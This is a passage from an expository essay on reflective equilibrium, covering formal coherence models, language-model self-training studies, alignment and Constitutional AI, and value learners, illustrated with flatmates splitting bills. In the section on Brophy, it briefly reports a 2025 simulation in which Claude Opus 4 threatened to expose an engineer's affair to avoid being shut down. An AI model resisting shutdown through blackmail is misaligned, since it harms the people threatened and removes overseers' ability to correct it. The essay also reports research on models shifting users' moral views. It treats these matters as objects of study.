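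A constructivist can instead treat reflection like the trial. The person's values are then the content of the state that scores best, and a run that ends elsewhere is a failed attempt to work them out. This does not require independent moral facts, because the score depends on the person's own initial judgments and weights. It also fits Street's view that people can be wrong about what withstands scrutiny from their own standpoint. However, nobody can check whether a state is the best one on topics of realistic size, so people may never know what they value.

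Beisbart and Brun suggest treating equilibrium as an ideal that real people can only approach. This suits their purpose of justifying a theory that helps someone understand a topic, because an imperfect theory can still give some understanding. The suggestion is riskier for values, because states with nearly the same score can contain opposite judgments. The two equilibria in the table have exactly the same score but contradict each other on most sentences. Someone who comes within a thousandth of the best score may therefore still differ from the best state on the judgment that matters.

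Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, take a position between the two readings. They hold that going through the steps adds nothing to the justification of a view, but reconstructing a possible sequence of steps is often the only way to tell whether the view's trade-offs are defensible. They would not require every step to be an improvement, since a person may have to accept a temporary setback to escape a dead end. But the person must be able to explain why they gave up or changed earlier judgments, and the resulting view should show why those judgments had seemed reasonable.

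This requirement is attractive for constructed values because Maria can more easily recognise a result as hers if she can explain what she gave up for it. When a random draw settles a tie, part of that explanation is missing. In the equilibrium with the theory {s2}, the person can explain that giving up s3 and reversing s4 made a much simpler theory possible. But giving up s7 and reversing s6 would have done the same, and the person cannot explain why they made one pair of changes rather than the other.

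### Who may set the weights

If the best score determines a person's values, the weights help to determine them too. The weights set how much a simple principle is worth compared with a judgment one would have to give up for it, which is itself an evaluative question. Beisbart and Brun do not see it as a problem that people with different weights reach different equilibria, because different goals naturally favour different theories, but someone still has to choose the weights.

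If particular weights are part of the definition of reflective equilibrium, whoever defines the method imposes one attitude to simplicity on everyone. A Kantian could accept this only with a proof that all valuing requires those weights. If the weights depend on the topic and context, someone has to judge which weights are appropriate. For Baumberger and Brun, that depends on the purpose of the inquiry. A model of social segregation should be simple if researchers want to understand the basic mechanisms, but detailed if they want to predict how a particular area will change. Similarly, Maria may care a lot about simplicity if the rule has to prevent arguments for years, and very little if she is splitting a single bill. The purpose is hers, so on a Humean view she has the best claim to set the weights.

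She might then ask whether her weights are reasonable. She could look for a reflective equilibrium about how much simplicity matters, but that search would need its own weights, and so on without end. Baumberger and Brun answer this kind of worry with holism, the view that justification ultimately depends on how all of a person's views fit together. A goal such as simplicity needs support like anything else, and people can revise it while they reflect. The exact weights then come out of the process, so she doesn't need to settle them before it starts.

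The 2021 model cannot work this way, because its proofs assume fixed weights. Choosing the weights that maximize the achievement function would not work either. The function is a weighted average, so it is highest when all the weight goes to the measure with the highest value. Maria could leave her initial judgments unchanged, give faithfulness a weight of 1 and get a perfect score without any reflection.

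One could instead check whether the result supports the weights that produced it. Suppose the pool includes the sentence "A simpler scheme is worth giving up a judgment about a single case", which Maria initially rejects. She might come to accept it under weights that favour systematicity but keep rejecting it under weights that favour faithfulness, in which case both sets of weights would pass the check. Holism can stop the regress, but it may leave her with even more equilibria to choose from.

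A Humean can stop the regress more simply. If the weights express Maria's own attitude to such trade-offs, they need no prior justification, just as her initial judgments need none. But nobody's attitude is precise enough to yield exact weights.

The weights often don't need to be known precisely. In the trolley example, a person who would rather accept three principles than give up s2 must give faithfulness more than four times the weight of systematicity. A few such decisions are enough to infer limits on the weights, which fits Baumberger and Brun's advice to settle trade-offs piecemeal. In those cases the person's decision determines the weights rather than following from them, so the model becomes useful only when it applies the same trade-off to new conflicts. Using it this way assumes that the person would treat the new conflicts the same way.

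The answers will usually leave a range of possible weights. Because of Beisbart and colleagues' proof about mixtures, we only need to check the sets of weights at the corners of that range. If these have different optima, the person's attitudes may not settle the question, as in a tie.

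## Language models as the reasoners in reflective equilibrium

Somebody has to supply the sentences, arguments and initial judgments that the formal models calculate with. In most studies so far, researchers wrote these by hand or had a computer draw them at random. A language model, a program that learns to predict words from large amounts of text, could instead infer them from what Maria has written. It could also make the adjustments itself, deciding without a scoring function which of her judgments and principles to revise.

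If the language model only proposes sentences and arguments, Maria can inspect each one, and a known rule then calculates the result. If the model also makes the adjustments, the result depends on what the model learned in training about which judgments to keep, and that is not written out anywhere for people to inspect.

### Supplying the sentences and arguments

A language model could read the flat's messages from the past year, extract sentences such as "the dark room should cost less", and ask Maria which ones she accepts. It would then need to find the arguments that connect them. The principle that each pays for what they use does not imply a heating charge without the further premise that someone who works from home uses more heating. People usually leave such premises unstated, and a language model could propose them for Maria to accept or reject.

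A language model could also search for arguments more thoroughly than a person would. In a valid argument, the premises and the negation of the conclusion cannot all be true. Finding every argument with one or two premises therefore requires checking all pairs and triples of sentences for contradictions, including every combination of negations. For a pool of 25 sentences, the size of Rechnitzer's reconstruction of Thomson's article, this means checking 1,200 pairs and 18,400 triples.

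If the language model wrongly labeled even 1 percent of the triples as contradictory, it would add about 184 invalid arguments, and any of them could make Maria give up a judgment she had no reason to doubt. Asking the same question many times and taking the median answer, as Huntsman does, removes random errors but not those the language model makes every time. But Maria would only have to check the arguments that led to changes in her judgments during the run.

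### Why a language model's judgments conflict

In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (2022), Gregor Betz, who helped create the 2021 model, and Kyle Richardson studied what happens when a language model adjusts its own judgments. They started with two examples of contradictory output from the models of the time. One model placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Delphi, a system for moral judgments, rated it wrong to hurt the cat to save the dog, wrong to hurt the dog to save the cat, and equally wrong to let both die.

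Their explanation is that a language model learns from many authors and becomes more confident in a sentence the more often those authors assert it. Even if each author is consistent, the combined result may not be. Social choice theorists call this a discursive dilemma. It could arise in Maria's flat as follows:

| | Each pays for what they use | Working from home uses more heating | Whoever works from home pays extra |
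|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Yes | No | No |
| First flatmate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second flatmate | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion. A language model that learned from their messages might accept both premises and still reject the conclusion.

Betz and Richardson measure how serious such a contradiction is. They take three sentences that cannot all be true, pick the two in which the model has the least confidence, add those two confidences and subtract 1. If the result is above zero, it is the degree of the violation. In the example, two-thirds of the flatmates support each of the majority's three positions, so the degree is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3.

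This measure comes from fuzzy logic, in which sentences can be true to a degree. But the same numbers are coherent under the laws of probability, because we can assign each flatmate's set of views a probability of one-third. Whether the model contradicts itself in such a case depends on whether we treat its confidence as acceptance or only as a degree of belief.

### A model that trains on its own conclusions

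To test their explanation, Betz and Richardson created artificial societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors who wrote about the order of 200 items, which one can think of as tennis players ordered by height. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of the players and wrote short texts that often contained arguments, such as "a is taller than b, b is taller than c, a is taller than c". In half the societies, authors could only compare players who were close together in their ranking.

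Each of the 120 societies produced 101,000 texts. For each society, the researchers trained a separate small T5 language model from scratch on only that society's texts. To measure a model's confidence that one player was taller than another, they hid the word between the two names and recorded the probability the model assigned to "taller".

Some models violated up to one in five of the constraints that a consistent ranking must satisfy. Models tended to be more inconsistent when their authors' combined votes were too, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson say this strongly suggests that the way the models combine judgments causes the contradictions. But with that correlation, inconsistency in the votes accounts for only about 29 percent of the variation in inconsistency between models, so other causes probably matter too.

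The researchers then had each model train on its own writing. Each step of this self-training had four parts:

1. The program picked 200 sentences in which the model had high confidence and used each as the opening of a text.
2. The model wrote five continuations of each opening. Having learned from texts that contain arguments, it often wrote down something that followed from what came before.
3. The program kept the well-formed sentences from texts that had at least six of them and were among the 15 percent the model rated most probable.
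4. The program hid the relation word in these sentences and trained the model to fill it in.

A run consisted of 600 such steps, and each model went through four runs. A model sometimes wrote a conclusion it had little confidence in, and training on that sentence then raised its confidence in the conclusion. Once the model was confident in nearly everything it wrote, further training changed little. Betz and Richardson regard this state as the equilibrium.

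Self-training removed most of the contradictions. In societies of 15 authors who disagreed a lot and could only compare nearby players, the share of violated constraints fell from roughly 15 percent to less than 4 percent. Additional training on the authors' original texts did not produce a similar improvement. Overconfident models lost much of their confidence at first but regained some of it as the contradictions continued to disappear, so the models did not become consistent just by becoming undecided. The changes became smaller over time, and the models that were most inconsistent at the start moved furthest from their initial judgments.

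Betz and Richardson call their conception of reflective equilibrium "thin". The artificial language has no general sentences, so the model has judgments but no principles. It also has no counterpart to faithfulness, because the initial judgments only influence which texts the model writes. The model is closer to a constraint network than to the 2021 model, except that nobody has to specify the links.

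The equilibrium also isn't any one person's. The model starts with a blend of up to 25 people's views and makes it more consistent, so it may end with a ranking that none of them held. This may be acceptable when the question has a factual answer, such as who is taller. But a consistent blend of everybody's values is not what Maria needs if she wants to work out her own.

The researchers continued this work in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), which treats the model's confidence as a degree of belief subject to the laws of probability. According to *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, a summary by their group, DebateLab@KIT, the study also examined how a model takes in new evidence. A newly learned belief spread properly to the model's other beliefs only if the model trained on its own texts.

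Both studies are now mainly of historical interest as evidence about what language models can do, since current models are far larger and better at drawing inferences. They still show that a system can become more consistent without being explicitly told to. Betz and Richardson left open whether this kind of self-training would work on moral judgments in ordinary language.

### Alignment as wide reflective equilibrium

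Developers already adjust their language models in several rounds to make them behave acceptably, a task known as alignment. The philosopher Matthew Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that this process resembles wide reflective equilibrium and would improve if developers followed the method more closely. He matches the parts of the method to the stages of training:

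| Part of the method | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|
| Initial judgments | The raw text from which the model first learns, with all its prejudices and contradictions |
| Considered judgments | Example answers that people have selected, and people's rankings of the model's answers |
| Principles | Written principles, the aims of the reward system, and the regularities in the trained model's behaviour |
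| Background theories | Ethical theories, law, psychology, and evidence about the effects of AI |
| Mutual adjustment | Repeated rounds of feedback, testing and retraining |

The comparison is helpful in places. People who rank a model's answers filter them, somewhat as Rawls filtered out judgments made in anger or haste. Brophy also compares red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, to the search for counterexamples in philosophy.

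But Brophy does not assign the parts consistently. He counts a developer's written principles as principles in one place and as background theories in another, and he treats the model's answers sometimes as its considered judgments and sometimes as a sign of its principles. The first inconsistency matters because principles have to be open to revision when they conflict with cases, while background theories, as Daniels insisted, need independent support. Brophy concedes that a developer's principles are instructions to the model and not an independently supported theory.

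Brophy's main comparison is with Constitutional AI, a method that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers in light of these principles, then trains on the revised answers. An AI system then compares answers according to the constitution, and its preferences replace human rankings. Brophy objects that the adjustment may run in only one direction, because the answers change to fit the principles while the principles stay fixed.

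Brophy therefore proposes using specific cases to revise the constitution as well. Developers would draft principles with input from experts and the public, test them on specific scenarios, examine them in light of ethical theories and the sciences, and revise whatever doesn't fit. A program would score how well the model's judgments, principles and background theories cohere, and if the score stayed low, humans would supervise a review of the constitution. He also suggests having models with different moral outlooks debate each other, and regularly asking a model whether and why its view of a type of case has changed.

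Brophy presents these ideas as preliminary and does not test them. The coherence score faces the same difficulty as the 2021 model's achievement function, since somebody must decide how much each kind of conflict counts. Coherence alone also cannot show whether the principle or the case is at fault. Brophy gives the example of a 2025 Anthropic simulation in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. He describes this as a disequilibrium, but nobody would respond by weakening the principle against blackmail. The developers would treat the behaviour as an error because they already hold firm views about blackmail.

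This suggests that the developers do most of the reflecting. Brophy accepts this too. He thinks language models lack consciousness and genuine understanding, so the people who design the training have to do the critical reflection. On this reading, an aligned model expresses its developers' equilibrium, with whatever public input they choose to include.

Since Brophy's proposal, Anthropic has replaced its constitution's list of standalone principles with explanations of why its Claude models should act in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases (*Claude's new constitution*, January 2026). Explanations could help with reflective equilibrium, because a case in which the stated reason for a principle does not apply is grounds for changing the principle. But Brophy's criticism applies to any constitution that is not revised in response to cases, even if it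 explains its principles.

### Is optimisation a kind of reflection?

A more basic objection concerns how developers train these systems. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, find reflective equilibrium a useful analogy for how training balances competing moral aims, but they deny that optimisation fully amounts to it. Optimisation looks for the best way to meet a goal specified in advance, while reflective equilibrium revises the principles and judgments themselves.

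Their own proposal illustrates the difference. They imagine an AI legal adviser that keeps a client's secrets unless the secrets reveal a serious enough threat to other people. An evaluator presents a series of similar cases in which the threat gradually increases, and finds the point where the adviser breaks confidentiality. If the evaluator thinks this point is too high, he or she can train the model with the following reward:

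R_total = α · R_prof − β · D(π, π_ref)

R_prof increases as the model gets closer to the professional ethics the evaluator wants. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new behaviour π departs from the existing behaviour π_ref. The numbers α and β set how much each part counts.

The second part works like faithfulness because it discourages large departures from the starting point. But the first part contains the desired threshold, which the evaluator chooses in advance. Training can bring the model closer to that threshold but cannot show that the threshold is wrong. Asscher and Musolesi acknowledge that the choice is subjective.

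The same objection does not rule out the 2021 model. That model also maximises a fixed achievement function, but the function contains no particular principle, so the person can replace a principle with its opposite during a run. The objection therefore depends on which parts of the person's view a process can change, not on whether it optimises something. The 2021 model can revise judgments and principles but not the function's weights or the sentence pool, whereas training on a fixed constitution revises only the language model's behaviour.

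Betz and Richardson's self-training has no target for the model's final beliefs, because the training texts change along with the model. This avoids the objection about a fixed goal, but the method includes no principles, so it can revise only one of the two parts of a reflective equilibrium.

Asscher and Musolesi also describe reflective equilibrium as a compromise between demands that form a hierarchy, and connect it with Rawls's "lexical priority", where one principle must be fully satisfied before the next applies. This makes the analogy less clear, because lexical priority is part of the content of Rawls's theory of justice, while the method he uses to defend the theory gives neither principles nor judgments a fixed priority.

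### How stable are the judgments?

If a language model does the adjusting itself, its judgments should not depend on irrelevant details, or it may revise a principle because of how somebody phrased a case. The most detailed evidence comes from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). They had four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) decide who was at fault in 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

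The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everybody or nobody, or give no verdict. The researchers then altered the stories while keeping the moral conflict the same. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered stories and agreed that the core conflict was intact in all of them.

| What changed | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the model judged the same story again | 4–13%, depending on the model |
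| Small details, such as the weather or one irrelevant sentence | 7.5% |
| The point of view, for example from "I" to "the main person" | 24.3% |
| The form of the instructions, such as explanation before verdict | 32.4% |

Changing small details made almost no difference beyond the models' ordinary variation. Retelling the story from another point of view changed about a quarter of the verdicts. The form of the instructions mattered most. When asked in three different ways, a model gave the same verdict all three times in only 35.7 percent of cases.

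The last two figures probably overstate the problem for typical cases. They come from a smaller sample of 1,200 stories and variants, chosen so that each of the four main verdicts appeared equally often. The sample therefore includes many cases in which nobody was at fault, and verdicts on those cases were the least stable. Some of the apparent changes may also be sorting errors, because one of the three ways of asking let the model answer freely, and another model then sorted the answers into verdicts. Two people who sorted 100 of these answers agreed with each other on the verdict only 66 percent of the time, though they agreed 89 percent of the time on whether the narrator was to blame.

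Other changes are harder to classify as mistakes. The models blamed the narrator more often when the story mentioned that most people thought he or she had overreacted. A careful person might also take their opinion into account, since they may know something the story leaves out. But a model helping Maria reflect could then move towards her flatmates' opinion simply because she mentions it.

Irrelevant material in the conversation can also affect a model's moral judgments. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) placed morally irrelevant passages before the cases in three collections of moral questions. Compared with neutral passages, negative ones sometimes made the models less likely to choose the more helpful action, and positive ones sometimes made them more likely to.

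*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gives models pairs of situations and asks which is morally worse, to test whether the answers form a consistent ranking. If a model answers that lying is worse than stealing, stealing is worse than breaking a promise, and breaking a promise is worse than lying, no ranking fits its answers. Betz and Richardson measured the same kind of failure with their imaginary tennis players. The researchers present each pair in both orders, because language models are known to favour certain positions in a list. They consider it unsettled whether order effects are larger in language models than in people, who also judge Switch differently after Push.

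The models Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested are no longer the strongest available, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. The results also apply mainly to language models that make the adjustments themselves. If the model only supplies the material, Maria gives the verdicts, and the model needs only to identify contradictions between sentences reliably. It may do this well even if its judgments about blame are unreliable.

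### Using inconsistency as a test

Software engineers have used a related idea to find unethical advice from language models. *Oops, Did I Just Say That?* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces EthicsSuite, a collection of complex moral scenarios, and a procedure called suggest-critique-reflect. Deciding whether a suggestion is unethical usually takes a human expert, but the procedure turns the question into one a program can check automatically. The researchers found 109,824 unethical suggestions from seven popular models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They also used the procedure to repair suggestions while a model was running, and report valid repairs for a considerable number of those from ChatGPT and Llama-13B.

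The total is a count, not a rate, and it is large partly because a program can run a huge number of tests. Its accuracy depends on the automatic critique being right.

ReEq, a later study by some of the same researchers in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*, draws explicitly on reflective equilibrium and aims to detect and reduce ethically inconsistent suggestions. Asscher and Musolesi cite it as an example of how reflective equilibrium can help reconcile competing moral aims in language models.

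Testing for inconsistent suggestions is easier than testing for unethical ones, because one can show that two pieces of advice conflict without knowing which is right. But a model that always advised against renting to foreigners would pass any consistency test, just as the 2021 model returns a systematic prejudice unchanged. Removing an inconsistency can even make a model's advice worse, if the model drops the good suggestion and keeps the bad one.

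### Whose equilibrium is it?

Even a perfectly consistent language model could lead Maria to an equilibrium that reflects the model's views more than hers. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) shows how this might happen. In two preregistered experiments with 15,985 exchanges in total, people talked with a model set up to follow either deontological principles, which forbid certain acts even if they would do more good overall, or utilitarian principles, which judge acts by their overall benefit. People's moral inclinations shifted towards their model's principles, and the shift also affected how they evaluated public policies.

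Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes research in which a language model's advice influenced people more than they realised.

Changing one's mind in a conversation can be reasonable, as when Maria adopts a flatmate's principle because the flatmate gave a good argument for it. The experiments are also a special case, because the researchers deliberately gave each model a one-sided outlook. But any language model that helps people reflect will have some moral leanings from its training, and if millions of people use the same model, it could push them all in the same direction.

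This weakens Cailloux and Meinard's test as a safeguard. If the language model that proposed a judgment also writes the counterarguments, Maria's continued agreement may only reflect how well the model argued. Having her work through the same questions with two models of opposite leanings would be a better check. If she reached the same conclusions with both, neither model's leaning could explain them. If not, she would at least know which of her conclusions depended on the model.

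One could also record Maria's judgments before she talks to any language model and use them as the initial judgments in the 2021 model, where faithfulness gives them some protection. This would limit the language model's influence but not remove it, because the language model would still help determine which sentences are in the pool, and therefore which principles Maria can reach.

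## Reflective equilibrium models as the synthesis step of a value learner

A value learner that handles the bills in Maria's flat would collect her remarks over several months and then have to act on them, for instance by deciding whether someone pays extra for heating. An engineer who wanted to use a reflective equilibrium model to synthesize the remarks before the learner acts would first specify the model's inputs and required outputs.

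The input is incomplete and conflicting, and Maria holds some of her views much more firmly than others. The step has to produce verdicts or a ranking, including for cases she never mentioned. It also has to produce some measure of uncertainty, so that the system can hold back where her views don't determine an answer.

Beisbart and colleagues built their model to clarify a method of justification and do not propose it as the synthesis step of a value learner. The comparison below and the calculations about Maria's flat are therefore inferences from the model's rules.

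### Two published demands

Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9 describes how an AI system could combine one person's preferences into a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible course of events. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the system infers most of the preferences itself, but people have to build in the right assumptions, definitions, learning method and synthesis process.

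Armstrong starts from "partial preferences". Each compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor, and is weighted by its strength. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the system sorts these preferences into levels and combines them from the top down, updating the procedure after each level. The higher levels contain preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be more generous.

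Armstrong says that this procedure constructs the utility function rather than discovering it, but that the result is not a reflective equilibrium. The procedure removes preferences that rest on factual mistakes, but if the person is bigoted, the utility function will be bigoted too. He wants the result to be adequate rather than elegant, because pursuing elegance might sacrifice preferences the person really has. This directly challenges the systematicity criterion, since on Armstrong's terms simplicity should count only as much as Maria wants it to.

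In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wants a powerful AI system to act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, rather than simply on a summary of their present preferences. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so someone who knows this does not help Fred by handing him box A.

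Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far one can trust such an extrapolation:

- Spread is high when the person could end up wanting any of several things.
- Muddle is high when the person's wishes contradict each other.
- Distance is high when it would be hard to explain the result to the person as he or she is now.

If spread and muddle are too high, the system should leave the problem pending instead of guessing, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. Yudkowsky also wants the system to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, though by the end of the essay he no longer thinks the first version must include this rule.

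We can translate his measures into the terms of the 2021 model. Several equilibria from one starting point correspond to spread, and contradictions among the judgments correspond to muddle. The number of initial judgments the person has to give up is a crude measure of distance, because one large reversal can be harder to explain than three small ones.

### How well the model fits

| What the step needs | What the 2021 model offers |
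|---|---|
| Room for missing views | Yes; the person can leave any sentence open |
| A way to handle conflicts | An explicit trade-off, though some contradictions can survive |
| Unequal firmness | Nothing; every judgment counts the same |
| Degrees of better and worse | Nothing; the person accepts a sentence, rejects it or leaves it open |
| Verdicts on new cases | Only if the pool already contains the sentence and its arguments |
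| A measure of uncertainty | A list of tied equilibria without probabilities |
| An explanation for the person | A record of every revision, except that random draws have no reason behind them |
| Realistic size | Exact answers only for very small topics |

The record is an advantage over training a system directly on Maria's messages. Such a system might reach the same verdict on heating, but it would not list the judgments it had overridden. With the 2021 model, Maria can see that she lost one judgment and reversed another in exchange for a single principle, and she can say whether the exchange was worth it.

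The model's arguments also keep information that simpler methods lose. Armstrong first planned to turn each partial preference into a utility function, multiply it by its weight and add up the results. In *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, he reports that this fails because two options can get the same total even though the only direct comparison between them favours one.

In one such case, Maria prefers having the landlord pay for heating to splitting the bill by use, splitting it by use to splitting it equally, and splitting it equally to splitting it by income. If each preference adds half a point to the better option and subtracts half a point from the worse one, splitting by use and splitting equally both get 0, so her direct preference between them is lost. In the 2021 model, each comparison could be a sentence, with arguments stating that if one option beats a second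 and the second beats a third, the first beats the third. Her three comparisons would then imply the full ranking. But ten options would require 45 comparison sentences, far more than the model can search completely.

Amounts of money cause a different problem. One could represent a heating charge by the sentences "at least €10", "at least €20" and "at least €30". Each sentence would count separately towards account and faithfulness, so heating would have up to three times the influence of a yes-or-no question, only because someone chose three thresholds.

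A theory helps with new cases. The principle that each person pays for what they use can cover a dishwasher nobody has mentioned, once a person or a language model adds a sentence about the dishwasher and an argument connecting it to the principle. Armstrong instead suggests grouping similar preferences and using machine learning to extend each group to all possible situations. A commenter on his agenda objected that someone who values conscious experience may have no idea which physical systems are conscious, so there is nothing clear to extend. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this. A principle does not solve that problem either, since Maria would still have to decide what counts as "use".

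The forum post *Reflective Equilibria and the Hunt for a Formalized Pragmatism* proposes a more flexible format called a normative map. The nodes are theories, intuitions, actions or even people, and each has a credence between 0 and 1. Each link has a number for how much one node influences another. If a theory has a very counterintuitive consequence, the user should become less sure of the theory and slightly more sure of the consequence. Software would point out conflicts and cases where many opinions rest on the same source.

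Such a map would supply degrees of conviction and a way to add new values, both of which the 2021 model lacks. In the post's example, somebody who values security records on the map that as few people as possible should be killed. The map then predicts that they will approve of complete government surveillance, but they do not, and they realise that privacy belongs on the map too. The proposal contains no formula for updating the credences and no rule for deciding when the map is finished. It describes a tool for reflection, so a value learner would still need a synthesis step.

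### Five judgments and two principles

We can use Maria's flat to illustrate case C from the 2021 paper and see what happens when the model leaves a choice open. The highest earner has the largest room, everybody uses the internet equally, and one flatmate works from home. Maria accepts all five judgments in the first column. The other columns show whether each principle implies the judgment or its negation.

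| Maria's judgment | Everyone pays for what they use | Flatmates share costs in proportion to income |
|---|---|---|
| A guest who stays for a month should contribute | Implies it | Silent |
| The internet bill should be split equally | Implies it | Contradicts it |
| The highest earner should pay the most rent | Implies it | Implies it |
| Whoever works from home should not pay extra for heating | Contradicts it | Implies it |
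| The highest earner should pay the most for a window that a storm breaks | Silent | Implies it |

The income principle does not cover guests because they are not flatmates, and the use principle does not apply to the window because nobody's use caused the damage.

With the 2021 weights, the model gives Maria two equilibria with the same score of about 0.992. In one, she adopts the use principle, reverses her judgment on heating and drops her judgment about the window. In the other, she adopts the income principle, reverses her judgment on the internet bill and drops her judgment about guests. In Yudkowsky's terms, the result has spread even though her views had no muddle at the start.

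### What to do about the heating

The heating bill is due. The use principle implies that the flatmate who works from home should pay an extra €30 a month, and the income principle implies no such charge. The value learner could follow any of four policies:

| Policy | Extra charge for heating |
|---|---|
| Pick one equilibrium at random | €30 or nothing, with equal chances |
| Act only on what both equilibria share | No verdict, so the existing arrangement continues |
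| Weight the equilibria equally | €15 |
| Ask Maria | Depends on her answer |

**Picking at random** always produces a decision, but the system can't give a reason for it to the flatmate who has to pay. It must also draw only once and keep the result. If it drew separately for each bill, it would have a one-in-four chance of both charging extra for heating and splitting the internet bill by income. That would override two of Maria's firm views, while each equilibrium overrides only one.

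Yudkowsky is relaxed about this kind of chance. He jokes that he will roll dice for his system's random seeds and auction the dice on eBay. If people agree that they want another seed, the system can switch to it, because its first task is to work out what system people want. A billing program has no later step for making such a change unless somebody builds one.

**Acting on the shared content** is the most cautious policy. Here the equilibria share only the judgment that the highest earner should pay the most rent, but the policy can still settle some new cases. If the highest earner rents a parking space that nobody else uses, both principles imply that he or she should pay more for it than the others. However, each additional equilibrium can only shrink the shared content, so on a topic with many ties there may be hardly any left. The bills also have to be paid, so if the system gives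 no verdict, the existing arrangement continues and whoever set it up has in effect decided.

**Weighting the equilibria** works well for things that can be divided. Armstrong thinks that preferences are rarely so opposed that no compromise is possible, and everybody may well accept €15. But weighting cannot settle a yes-or-no choice, such as whether the flatmates keep a cat. The weights are also hard to justify, because equal scores do not mean that Maria is equally likely to prefer either result. Suppose somebody adds a principle about income after tax that has the same implications as the existing one about income before tax. There are now three tied equilibria, two of them based on income, and the charge falls to €10 although Maria's views about heating have not changed.

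A compromise can also hide disagreement. *Justice After Identity* (2026), a paper on language models and justice, warns that a single moderate answer can conceal clusters of judgments based on incompatible values. The paper is about judgments from different people, but a compromise can also hide conflicts among one person's judgments. Maria would see a charge of €15 and might not realise that her views support two incompatible schemes.

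**Asking Maria** respects her authority over her own values, but the 2021 model cannot make good use of her answer. If she says that the heating charge still seems petty, her answer adds nothing to the model's input, because that judgment is already on the list. The model would need a way to record that she holds this judgment more firmly than the others. If the judgment counted double in both account and faithfulness, the income equilibrium would score about 0.994 and the use equilibrium about 0.986, so a single question would break the tie. Strength of judgment is therefore the most urgent addition for a value learner.

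Larger topics would need more questions. When the linear version of the model leaves 41 tied optima, singling out one can take six yes-or-no questions, even if each splits the remaining optima as evenly as possible. The questions can also influence the answers. Armstrong warns that a question may create a preference where none existed, and that a system rewarded for satisfying preferences could steer people towards ones that are easy to satisfy. He would therefore use only short hypothetical questions that need no long introduction.

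Still, asking fits the way researchers increasingly describe value alignment. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a review of 172 papers, defines it as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents that has to manage the cognitive limits of both. For Maria's flat, the best policy is probably for the system to act on what the equilibria share and ask her about the rest. If a bill is due before she answers, it would use a compromise that she can easily reverse and tell her that it is a compromise.

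### Steering the result

Whoever sets up the model can change the outcome without changing any of Maria's views. If the program misses her message about the storm window, the use equilibrium scores about 0.998, while the income equilibrium still scores 0.992. The flatmate who works from home then has to pay the extra €30, even though the missing sentence has nothing to do with heating.

Wording has similar effects, because splitting a judgment into two sentences is equivalent to counting it double, though much harder to notice. Suppose the pool has two sentences about heating instead of one, one for autumn and one for winter, and Maria accepts both. The income equilibrium then wins by 0.994 to 0.986. Splitting the internet sentence instead would favour the use equilibrium by the same margin.

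Choosing the initial judgments gives a designer the most control over the result. Beisbart and colleagues prove that for every global optimum, there is some set of initial judgments from which a run can reach it. A designer who selects from hundreds of Maria's remarks cannot reach every optimum, but may reach quite a few. The designer can also steer the result through the weights and, in models like Baumgaertner and Lassiter's, through the order of cases.

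The best reply is that every way of forming a view depends on what the person considers and how someone describes it. A friend who asks Maria about heating but not about the window may steer her just as much. With an explicit model, the flatmate who has to pay can inspect the pool, add the missing sentence and run the model again. The system could also run many reasonable versions and report only the verdicts that hold in all of them. In all the versions above, the highest earner pays the most rent, but the verdict on heating varies.

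This reply is convincing for small pools that people inspect. But wording has no shortcut like testing the corners, which is enough to cover a range of weights. One can divide and phrase a topic in endlessly many ways, and someone has to decide which versions are reasonable.

Armstrong hopes that the remaining design choices will not matter much, because each version should at least avoid disasters. That is plausible, since Maria has many judgments that all count against disasters, but avoiding them does not settle closely balanced questions such as the heating charge. Yudkowsky admits that the programmers' choices will make huge differences, and that different starting definitions may lead to different self-consistent end points. He can accept this as long as people would be happy to live with any of those end points.

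As a test for fairness, he also suggests that designers ask what advice they would give to designers whose values they reject, and then follow it themselves. In the flat, the person who works from home and the person who pays for most of the heating should agree on rules for writing the pool before either knows the result. The proposal for normative maps similarly has users commit to their credences and the structure of the map before testing them. Such rules make deliberate steering harder, but they don't help with an overlooked message. If thousands of households used the same ready-made pool, one author's accidental choices would affect them all.

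### A stable result can still be wrong for the person

Even without steering, the model may reach a coherent result that the person rejects. Armstrong gives a general reason to expect this in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*. People who look for reflective equilibrium stop when they no longer have any urge to change their moral views, so they use those same views to judge whether they have finished. Their original intuitions help to produce the result, but the definition of a good result doesn't include those intuitions. If something goes wrong along the way, the person may therefore end up with views that are stable but terrible.

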